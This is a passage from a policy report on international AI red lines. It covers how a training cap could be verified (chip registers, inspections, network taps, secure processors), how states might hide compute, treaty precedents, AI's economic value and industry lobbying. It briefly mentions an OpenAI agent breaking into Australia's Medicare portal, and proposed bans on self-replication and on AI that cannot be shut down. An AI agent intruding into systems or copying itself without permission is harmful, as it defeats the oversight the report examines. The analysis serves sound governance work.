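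Only Scher and Thiergart estimate how long each method would take to set up. They have little confidence in the figures, which assume that governments work with the determination the United States showed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The estimates are measured from the start of such work, so the methods are not necessarily any closer to being ready two years after the estimates appeared.

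### Tracking chips

Frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips, and fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory, register its owner and location, and visit random samples to confirm that the chips were still there. Missing chips would suggest a hidden data centre. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres, because the world has tens of thousands of data centres and few of them house AI chips.

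The main weakness of a chip register is that nobody has kept a central record of the chips companies already own, so a government could hide some chips before the register opened. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023.

Chips could also help to verify their own locations. A server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip must be nearby. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone who extracted the key could move the chip and have another machine reply from the old location. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a determined state.

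### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre, check their identity numbers and install cameras to show whether anyone later moved them. Scher and Thiergart also propose that both sides monitor what passes through the entrances, as American and Soviet inspectors once did at each other's missile factories.

Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. Inspectors could find out by reading the code, which needs no new technology. But in a serious contest over AI, a government might guard its code and model weights as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

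Developers could reveal less if they kept a detailed record of each training run and inspectors repeated random parts of the run on separate computers to see whether the results matched. Both sides would have to trust those computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting state supply and operate them while the inspected state guards the building and limits how much information leaves it. A developer might still invent a record that passed the test, and researchers have not fully worked out how to detect this.

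### Satellites and power meters

Satellites can photograph a large data centre under construction, and infrared cameras can pick up the steady heat of one in use. Neither can reliably distinguish AI chips from other computers. A government could also hide a data centre underground, under water or in an ordinary-looking industrial building.

Scher and Thiergart think that searching for buildings might work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. A site with 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be much easier to hide.

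Power meters inside a known data centre are more informative, because training a model and running a finished one use electricity in different patterns. A developer could disguise training by slowing it down, perhaps by 20%, which a government could easily tolerate. To make this harder, inspectors could read the code once, record how much power the approved work uses, and afterwards check only that the readings still match.

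### Devices on and around the chips

Training spreads a model across thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange large amounts of data to stay synchronized. Answering users' questions takes a much smaller group of chips and sends little more than text to the outside. Inspectors could therefore require slow connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still serve users, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods because it uses existing equipment and does not expose code. It would hamper legitimate work with images and video, though, and it might fail if developers learned to train with less communication.

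Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips so inspectors could compare it with what the developer reported. The inspected state would worry that the taps were spying devices. For this reason, Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs that both sides can examine. The most thorough taps would also require manufacturers to redesign hardware around the chips.

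Chips with built-in security features could block unapproved system software and sign a record of their work, which would show more than any other method. But the security of existing chips is poor. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules in 2020. If inspectors found a flaw that software could not fix, replacing four million H100 chips would cost about $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting a separate secure processor beside each chip instead, in a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it.

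### Whistleblowers and interviews

Hiding a large violation requires many people to keep quiet. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Governments could offer whistleblowers rewards, anonymity and asylum, and let inspectors regularly interview staff in private. These methods need no new hardware and could expose any kind of cheating, including attempts to defeat the technical checks.

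A government could respond by using a small, carefully vetted team and watching it closely. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these methods work and expect them to work less well as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will then know what a company is doing.

The table shows what each method would require a state to reveal and how long Scher and Thiergart think it would take to set up.

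| Method | What it would show | What the inspected state reveals | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Who owns each chip, and where it is | Owners and locations | Under 1 year |
| Timed signals | Roughly where each chip is | Rough locations | 2–4 years |
| Counting chips on site | Whether any are missing | The inside of its data centres | Under 1 year |
| Reading code | What the chips are doing | Its code | 1–2 years |
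| Repeating parts of training | Whether reported training took place | Training records, on a shared computer | 1–5 years |
| Satellites | Large data centres | Nothing new | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the chips cannot join a large training run | The inside of its data centres | Under 1 year |
| Secure processors beside chips | What the chips are doing | Their activity, in protected form | 2–5 years |
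| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Access to its staff | Under 1 year |

Most methods of checking compliance that could be ready quickly involve giving foreign inspectors access to data centres or staff. Methods that protect secrets better need years of work. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often make up for missing technology, so the difficulty is partly political. In 2026 the United States and China could have started checking a cap on training, but only by giving each other access that neither had ever granted in AI.

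Little money had gone into making that access less intrusive. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in 2024 grants for secure processors and similar devices, which would buy fewer than 140 H100 chips.

### A worked example

In 2023 an American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. A chip like the H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

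- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of work for a single chip
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 30,000 chips = about 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days

At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $900 million. They would use about 36 megawatts, as much as 33,000 American homes.

A government could make the run less conspicuous by dividing the chips among six sites, each using 6 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres already had a capacity above 10 megawatts, so none of the six would stand out. Moving data between the sites would make training slower and more expensive, but they think a state determined to cheat would accept an extra cost of 30%. The run would still be hard to hide, mainly because 30,000 chips would be missing from the register and hundreds of people would probably know about it.

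By the same calculation, a smaller run of 10^24 operations would need only 300 chips for 96 days. Scher and Thiergart also cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls about threefold every year. At that rate, in a little over four years, 10^24 operations would be enough to train a model that now takes 10^26. A limit that inspectors could enforce at first would become steadily harder to enforce unless they also monitored smaller groups of chips.

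### Models that already exist

Checks on training reveal little about who has or runs a finished model. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without training anything. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, and a register of chips won't show who has a copy. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it, and some small models run on a laptop.

Baker and colleagues designed their system for activities that use thousands of chips for months, and most of their methods would miss a small group misusing a powerful model. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the model's weights in a few heavily guarded data centres and monitoring all use there, which might work if the weights are secret but not if they have already been published.

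The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was already in use, so even perfect checks on a training cap would not have exposed it.

### What the superintelligence treaty would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* shows how much checking a low cap would require. It proposes a cap of 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the run in the example, and would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed used above, they could reach 10^22 operations, the threshold for requiring approval, in under three weeks, but would take about five years to reach the cap.

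Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Police and intelligence agencies would search for unmonitored chips, because the drafters expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding some.

The draft also restricts research into better ways of training AI. Without this restriction, more efficient methods would eventually let people train dangerous models on home computers. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. The research restriction is probably the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because a researcher can work out a new method on paper, without the chips and power that training requires. The drafters estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have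 the relevant skills.

They accept that their checks would not stop a state from openly breaking the treaty, and for that they rely on sanctions and, if necessary, stronger measures. They also concede that governments would need more invasive controls if someone had already trained a dangerous model.

Finke asks how states would verify that it was safe to relax the limits, a question the other proposals mostly neglect. Everyone can tell when a fixed date has arrived, but AI might still be unsafe by then. A condition such as "researchers have solved the main safety problems" is closer to what governments care about, but they could argue for years about whether it had been met. Finke would prioritize accuracy over ease of verification. None of the past treaties Finke surveyed set out conditions for ending the whole agreement.

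Finke also recommends that a state give four months' notice before withdrawing, because a company has built a frontier data centre in about that time. Inspectors would have to work at a similar speed. If they took a year to find a hidden data centre, its owner might already have trained a model there.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that states will sometimes sign a ban they cannot verify. A party that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States accepted this partly because President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 and American nuclear weapons were a stronger deterrent.

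The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

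States agreed to the treaty without verification, but the lack of it made the treaty much less useful to those that obeyed it. The case is also a warning against relying on whistleblowers, because tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet programme and it still took more than 15 years for an insider to give Western governments a detailed account.

A proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention would have added declarations and visits, but the parties failed to agree on it. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the checks would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. American agencies and companies could make the same two objections to foreign inspectors in AI data centres.

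### Nuclear treaties

The 1963 ban on nuclear tests shows how verification can limit a treaty. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, but the Soviet Union offered no more than three. They never resolved this, so the treaty left out underground tests and covered only those that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

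By 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union had each agreed to let the other's inspectors live near one of its missile plants. The Soviet attitude to inspection had changed under Mikhail Gorbachev, which mattered more than any new instrument. A state's refusal to admit inspectors can therefore end when its leaders change their minds.

Most parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must admit inspectors from the IAEA. Finke calls this degree of international control unprecedented and attributes it to a strong belief in the danger of nuclear war. Few governments have expressed an equally strong belief in the danger of AI.

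Nuclear activity is also easier to detect than computation. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, and handling them leaves traces that inspectors can collect on a cloth. A chip leaves no comparable trace of the calculations it has performed, and from a distance it looks like any other computer equipment.

Nuclear inspections have sometimes missed violations. In the 1980s Iraq passed routine inspections while working on a bomb at undeclared sites. Inspectors uncovered the programme after the 1991 Gulf War, and in 1997 the IAEA's members approved stronger inspection rights. Baker and colleagues note that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services.

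States kept the treaty because imperfect inspections were still worth having. Wagman (2026) makes the same argument about AI in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Wagman, a former chair of the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, thinks that perfect verification is impossible and that states should aim to make cheating easy enough to detect, and the consequences serious enough, that complying becomes the better choice. Wagman proposes that states agree in advance on warning signs that would oblige them to slow down, such as AI doing much more AI research on its own. But many of those signs would appear first inside companies, where a rival government has the least access.

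### What China and the United States have said and done

Chatham House claims that China could not accept outside inspection of its models' confidential weights and training processes. Chatham House is judging China's position here and quotes no Chinese official in support. The claim is plausible, but American companies guard their weights just as closely, and an agreement need not expose anyone's weights. Inspectors can count chips or slow the connections between them without seeing a model. Even if Chatham House is right, China might still accept a register of chips.

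Chinese officials have reacted badly to one form of chip tracking. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips to keep them out of countries such as China. Later that month China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American legislators' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The dispute suggests that China would not trust checks built into American chips. But because it concerned a tool for enforcing American export controls, it is weak evidence of how China would respond to a system that both countries designed and had to accept.

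The American government has not opposed verification in principle. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". His proposal did not include checks on American AI.

### Which red lines needed verification

Verification was not a serious barrier to a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. The ban would be almost impossible to verify, because no nuclear-armed state would let a rival examine its command system. But a state that complied would lose little if a rival secretly broke the ban, because it would want human control of its own weapons anyway. Biden and Xi affirmed the principle of human control without any means of checking it, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system, shows that states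 could have made such a promise binding.

The same is true of AI-generated sexual images of children, for a different reason. No government gains an advantage over another by tolerating them, and states usually enforce treaties against crime through their own police and courts.

Governments could partly verify each other's compliance with a ban on releasing models that help people make biological weapons. They can test a published model themselves, but would need the developer's cooperation to test a secret one. The UK's AI Security Institute has already tried out a way of running confidential tests with Anthropic. A ban on self-replication would be harder to check, because the evidence would usually be in a company's records. But a company and its government have their own reasons to stop a model from copying itself without permission, so they would be less tempted to cheat.

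A ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to check. The same drone may be able to attack with or without a human's approval, depending on its software, and an army could change the software after an inspection. A state that obeyed the ban could then face an enemy whose weapons act faster because they don't wait for approval.

The difficulty of verifying compliance was the most serious barrier to a cap on training or a ban on superintelligence. A country that complied while its rival cheated could fall behind in a technology that both considered decisive, and the checks available in 2026 were either intrusive or untested. Governments could have begun with a register of chips and improved the checks later, but they never opened negotiations, where they would have had to decide how much access to allow. Better verification technology would have made negotiations easier, but it would not have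 addressed the American government's stated objection to any global governance of AI.

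## The economic value of AI to governments

Governments might refuse even a limit they could define and verify if it meant giving up too much of AI's economic value. They expect AI to raise incomes and tax revenue, and they would want those gains even if AI companies spent nothing on politics. How well this explains the lack of an agreement depends on the red line, because some would reduce those gains far more than others.

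### A general-purpose technology

Economists call a technology general-purpose if people use it across many sectors, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions. EIG (2026), an American research group, gives the internal combustion engine, electricity and the computer as examples. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI appears to have all three traits.

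AI's many uses could make it harder to prohibit than landmines. Armies that gave up landmines lost one weapon, and no hospital or factory had to change how it worked. But the same AI model may help a chemist look for new drugs, a manager plan production and an intelligence officer search intercepted messages, and a ban would take it away from all of them. A state that abstained alone would lose many small gains throughout its economy, while other states kept theirs.

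The argument applies to bans on a technology but much less to bans on particular uses of it. Computers are also general-purpose, yet in 2001 states agreed on a convention that makes hacking a crime.

### Investment and output

American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that capital spending by five American technology companies rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and was projected to exceed $800 billion in 2026. Both sources' figures include spending on things other than AI.

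China spends much less. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a forecast of $98 billion for Chinese AI investment in 2025, up 48% from 2024. That figure is a year older and may cover different kinds of spending, so the comparison is rough.

The American boom has so far added little to output. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that data-centre spending had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. Companies import most of the equipment, and imports don't count towards GDP.

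The White House Council of Economic Advisers was more optimistic. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), it reported that AI investment had increased GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, and that this seemed to rule out the lowest forecasts of AI's benefits. But spending on data centres shows very little about how useful the AI they run will be.

Those forecasts vary widely. The council lists Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise American GDP by 0.9% to 1.6% over ten years, Goldman Sachs's estimate of 7% for the world, and a paper that puts the American gain at 20% to 45%. At the high end, a simulation by the research group Epoch AI showed world output growing by 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

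Little of this was visible in the statistics by 2026. Carollo and colleagues judge that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small. In CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, the economist Philip Luck found that none of six measures of industries' exposure to AI predicted where productivity had accelerated by 2024.

### How far growth plans rest on AI

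Governments have begun to count on economic gains from AI. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for the US Congress, included a productivity gain from AI in its main forecast for the first time. Fortune (2026) reports that this gain raises projected output in 2036 by 1%, and that the Trump administration hopes technology will help make up for a smaller workforce.

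A 1% gain over a decade is small, but it matters to a government with large debts. Luck cites a CBO estimate that a lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in annual productivity growth moves the federal deficit by about $300 billion over ten years. CBO also expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) calculate that if AI added a further 0.5 points to annual productivity growth, debt would be lower by 39% of GDP. They warn that much of this saving could disappear if Congress let spending grow with the economy.

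Other governments have similar hopes. The Council of Economic Advisers thinks AI-led growth may be especially important to China and Europe, where growth has slowed. Wilkinson and colleagues report that Britain explicitly puts innovation ahead of regulation, and that worries about growth helped shift the European Union's focus from safety towards competitiveness. Poorer countries also hope that AI will help them develop. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes the international AI summits in Paris in 2025 and India in 2026 as a clear move from governance and safety towards innovation and national AI champions.

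These official hopes depend mostly on fairly ordinary AI. The council's analysis largely excludes AI that can do everything a person can, and existing models might well be enough to produce the 1% that CBO expects. A government could therefore renounce superintelligence and keep most of the growth in its published forecasts, though it would give up larger gains that ministers and investors may privately hope for.

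### What two red lines would cost

A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons would cost companies almost nothing, because no company sells that service and every civilian use of the same models would remain legal.

A cap on training could cost a great deal, and *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) provides figures for a rough estimate. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did typical tasks for a fixed payment, either without AI or with one of 13 models. Those with AI earned 81% more per minute, and each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by another 8%. Merali attributes 56% of that progress to more computation and 44% to better methods.

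To estimate the effect on the American economy over ten years, Merali multiplies three numbers:

- the share of tasks that AI can affect, 0.199
- the average productivity gain on those tasks, taken from the fifth year
- labour's share of costs, 0.57

If models keep improving at the recent rate, the gain on affected tasks is 175%, which implies a gain of about 20% for the whole economy (0.199 × 1.75 × 0.57). The same formula can be used to estimate the economic loss from a cap. The second row of the table assumes that better methods alone cut task times by 3.5% a year.

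| Scenario | Gain on affected tasks | Gain for the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Models keep improving at the recent rate | 175% | 19.9% |
| Computation stops growing, but methods improve | 117% | 13.2% |
| Models stop improving | 81% | 9.2% |

A cap that froze computation at its present level would cost nearly 7% of current output, or roughly $2 trillion a year in an economy of about $32 trillion, the size implied by CBO figures for 2026. The draft treaty against superintelligence could cost 11% or more because it sets a lower cap and limits research.

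These estimates are very uncertain. Merali measured the effect of computation too imprecisely to rule out zero, and the tasks in the study took an hour at most. Acemoglu forecasts that AI will add little more than 1% to output in total. If the forecast is right, a cap could hardly reduce output by more than that.

Merali also found that people got only part of the benefit of better models. On analytical tasks, the strongest models scored between 5 and 6 out of 7 alone, but people using them scored only about 4.3. The largest gains from better models may therefore come from letting them work without supervision, which several proposed red lines would restrict.

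*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), written for RAND, modelled two scenarios. In one, AI only assists people. In the other, it does tasks on its own at least as well as people do and can copy itself. The economy with autonomous AI grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, and was about 3.6 times as large by 2045. Sytsma assumed that developers had solved the safety problems, so the result shows what governments might gain from safe autonomous AI, not what they would lose by banning a dangerous version.

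A cap might also end the construction boom. In Furman's model, if data-centre spending fell back and the gains in AI share prices disappeared, American growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Governments would not welcome this slowdown, but it would be far from a recession.

### Where other red lines fall

The table ranks ten proposed lines roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The rankings are judgements about the civilian economy.

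| Red line | What a state would give up | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Automatic launch | Almost none |
| AI-generated sexual images of children | No legitimate business | Almost none |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Military advantage and some arms exports | Low |
| AI that passes itself off as human | Some sales and customer-service calls | Low |
| Help with biological weapons | Some answers to honest biologists | Low |
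| Copying without permission | Little, if approved copying stays legal | Low |
| AI that operators cannot always shut down | Models whose weights anyone can download, and perhaps others | Medium to high |
| AI that improves itself | Faster AI research | High |
| Training above a cap | Larger models | High |
| Superintelligence | Gains that nobody can estimate well | Possibly the highest |

A red line's position in the table can depend heavily on its wording. A ban on the ability to self-replicate, rather than the act of doing so, would belong near the bottom.

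Some red lines would have little economic effect but would restrict governments in other ways. A ban on autonomous weapons would matter far more to a defence ministry than to a finance ministry. Mass surveillance contributes little to growth, but some governments use it to control their populations.

The economic value of AI is therefore a good explanation for why governments did not agree to cap training, but it does little to explain why they did not agree to ban AI from launching nuclear weapons. A government might still refuse a ban that would do little economic damage if it feared that more damaging ones would follow.

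### Valuable technologies that states have restricted

States have restricted valuable technologies before, usually by banning one use and protecting the others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty pairs its ban on weapons with a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and reactors still generate about 9% of the world's electricity. Some countries have given up nuclear power, including Germany, which closed its last reactors in 2023. But each country made that decision for itself, and they had other sources of electricity.

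Human genetic modification followed a similar pattern. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine prohibits changes to the human genome that are meant to be inherited, but allows other changes to prevent or treat disease. Companies have since built a business on the permitted treatments. In November 2023 Britain approved the first medicine based on the gene-editing method CRISPR, for sickle cell disease and a related blood disorder. The prohibited use had hardly any market when states agreed to the ban. Even so, Britain and Germany never joined the convention.

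A widely supported ban can fail when some governments want to extend it to a use that others value, as happened with human cloning. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against cloning humans to produce babies, which hardly any government defended. The United States and others also wanted the treaty to ban cloning embryos for medical research, but Britain and several other states hoped this research would lead to new treatments. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead of a treaty, with 34 states voting against it.

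These cases, like the peaceful exemptions in the chemical weapons ban, suggest that governments could agree to narrow red lines, especially if negotiators keep them separate from limits on AI development. But none of these cases is a precedent for an international cap on a general-purpose technology itself.

### Whether limits could protect growth

A limit might also save as much money as it costs by preventing accidents and keeping the public's trust. The history of nuclear power offers some support for this. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978. High costs had already reduced orders before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but the accident made the industry harder to revive. After the Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and Italy closed its plants. A country can therefore lose the benefits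 of a technology because of another country's carelessness, which is a reason to want international rules.

Public distrust could slow AI in the same way. Dynan and colleagues suggest that AI might have little effect on productivity if people resist it. They cite a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center in which 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Still, Carollo and colleagues found that adoption was growing rapidly among both consumers and companies.

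The case is strongest for narrow red lines and testing rules, which would prevent some accidents at a modest cost. But governments can adopt many of these rules at home, as Australia planned to after the Medicare breach, and might gain much of the trust without waiting for a treaty.

Whether a cap on training is worth the economic loss depends on how much risk it would remove. On Merali's figures, freezing computation would leave output 5.6% lower than it would otherwise be. A government that cared only about output should accept that loss if the cap reduced the chance of a catastrophe that ended all production by more than 5.6 percentage points. That threshold is slightly above the median risk of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. A government that also valued its citizens' lives should accept the cap for a much smaller reduction in risk. But a state that limits its own AI bears the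 full economic loss while other countries share the added safety, so each has a reason to wait for the others to limit theirs first.

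## Lobbying by AI companies

One explanation for the lack of binding red lines by the end of 2026 is that AI companies had persuaded governments, especially the American government, not to negotiate them. These companies would bear much of the cost of a limit on AI, and they have the money to lobby against one.

AI companies could have opposed a binding agreement by lobbying officials directly, helping to elect politicians who were against limits, or getting sympathetic people appointed as advisers. They could also have warned that limits would let China win, or promised to regulate themselves so that a law seemed unnecessary. If the United States had signed a treaty, companies could still have tried to block it in the Senate, where ratification needs the consent of two-thirds of members. Disclosure records show large sums spent on lobbying and elections, but nearly all of the known effort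 concerned domestic law.

### Direct lobbying in Washington

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, but many of the clients were not AI companies. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found that clients in nearly every sector lobbied on AI that year, and that software and services companies accounted for only 30% of the lobbyists.

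The table shows what six companies spent on federal lobbying in 2026. Meta's figures come from Fortune (2026) and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Nvidia's come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. The rest come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting.

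| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | January to March | $7.1 million |
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million |
| Google | January to June | about $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | January to June | about $5 million |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million |
| Nvidia | April to June | $1.25 million |

The largest companies' lobbying figures also cover subjects such as privacy, trade and digital taxes, so they overstate lobbying on AI. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, while Anthropic's spending almost tripled and OpenAI's nearly doubled. The increase continued into the third quarter, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

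These companies mostly lobbied about American rules. Axios reported in *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) that Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards in the second quarter. Digi.no lists data centres and controls on advanced models among the companies' concerns. Congress also had many bills for them to lobby on, and POGO cites a count of at least 99 related to AI.

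None of these reports mentions lobbying against an international agreement on red lines. This is only weak evidence that companies would have accepted one, because no state had proposed a treaty for them to oppose, and American disclosure rules do not cover what a company tells foreign diplomats.

### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reported that these committees had spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress by election day.

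The money came from two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic also gave millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

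The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election and spent mostly on safe seats. It put $4.8 million into one competitive race, for a Senate seat in South Carolina, and its candidate lost. Most Republicans either network backed in close races also lost. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

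This spending also targeted domestic law. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a campaign to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), an article from Congressman Ted Lieu's office on his website, reports that donors hoped to influence AI bills in Congress. There was no treaty to vote on, though a senator who owed a seat to this money might later vote against one.

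### Lobbying in Brussels

European governments and companies weakened or delayed parts of the EU's AI Act, a binding law. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, and the final act put such models under separate rules. Chatham House reports that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the requirements for these models, citing competitiveness. Both countries had young AI companies to protect. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised the French company Mistral.

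In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in applying the EU's AI Act. The European Commission refused, but that November it proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses by up to 16 months. Chatham House also mentions slow growth and fear of an American backlash as sources of pressure. It puts the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels, across all digital subjects, at $175 million in 2025, over 50% more than four years earlier.

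The EU AI Act's bans on social scoring and several other uses took effect in February 2025, and the Commission's proposal did not postpone them. Companies lobbied mainly over duties that would apply to their ordinary products, which suggests that they care much less about narrow red lines. The lobbying in Brussels also concerned EU law rather than an international agreement.

### Advisers drawn from the industry

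Companies have little need to lobby officials who already share their views. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Donald Trump's adviser on AI in 2025 and later co-chair of the president's council on science and technology. In October 2026, Trump created a task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force. Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, is one of its vice chairs.

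Some officials also move from government into AI advocacy. In March 2026, a former White House deputy chief of staff launched a $100 million campaign to promote the administration's AI agenda, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026).

Careers like these show that industry views were well represented in the White House, but not who persuaded whom. Trump may have chosen Sacks because they already agreed. Another vice chair of the task force, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic that same month over recent security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

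### The argument about China

Companies that dislike a rule can argue that China will win if American developers have to follow it. This is effective because it presents a commercial interest as a national one. Leading the Future describes its purpose in terms of American leadership in AI.

Companies that want more regulation also argue that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives this as one reason to reject a pause in AI development, but also wants the United States to keep its export controls while coordinating with China on safety. The same fear can therefore support either refusing to negotiate or negotiating from a position of strength.

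The argument about China bears more directly on an international agreement than anything in the lobbying records. But it is hard to credit lobbyists with it, because defence officials would have worried about China for their own reasons even if no company had raised the subject.

### Voluntary commitments in place of law

When a government announces promises from companies, it can say that it has dealt with the problem. In July 2023, seven AI companies promised President Joe Biden that they would test their models before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, went further and promised to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level.

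Under the Seoul promise, each company sets something like a red line for itself. The company can change it when it becomes inconvenient, and no court can enforce it.

The most recent example is an accord that the leading developers signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, agreeing to police themselves. Amodei had published an essay calling for government-backed limits 17 days earlier. In November he wrote that a legal mandate was "the only way to ensure universal compliance", according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). On this occasion the White House seems to have preferred voluntary measures more strongly than some of the companies did.

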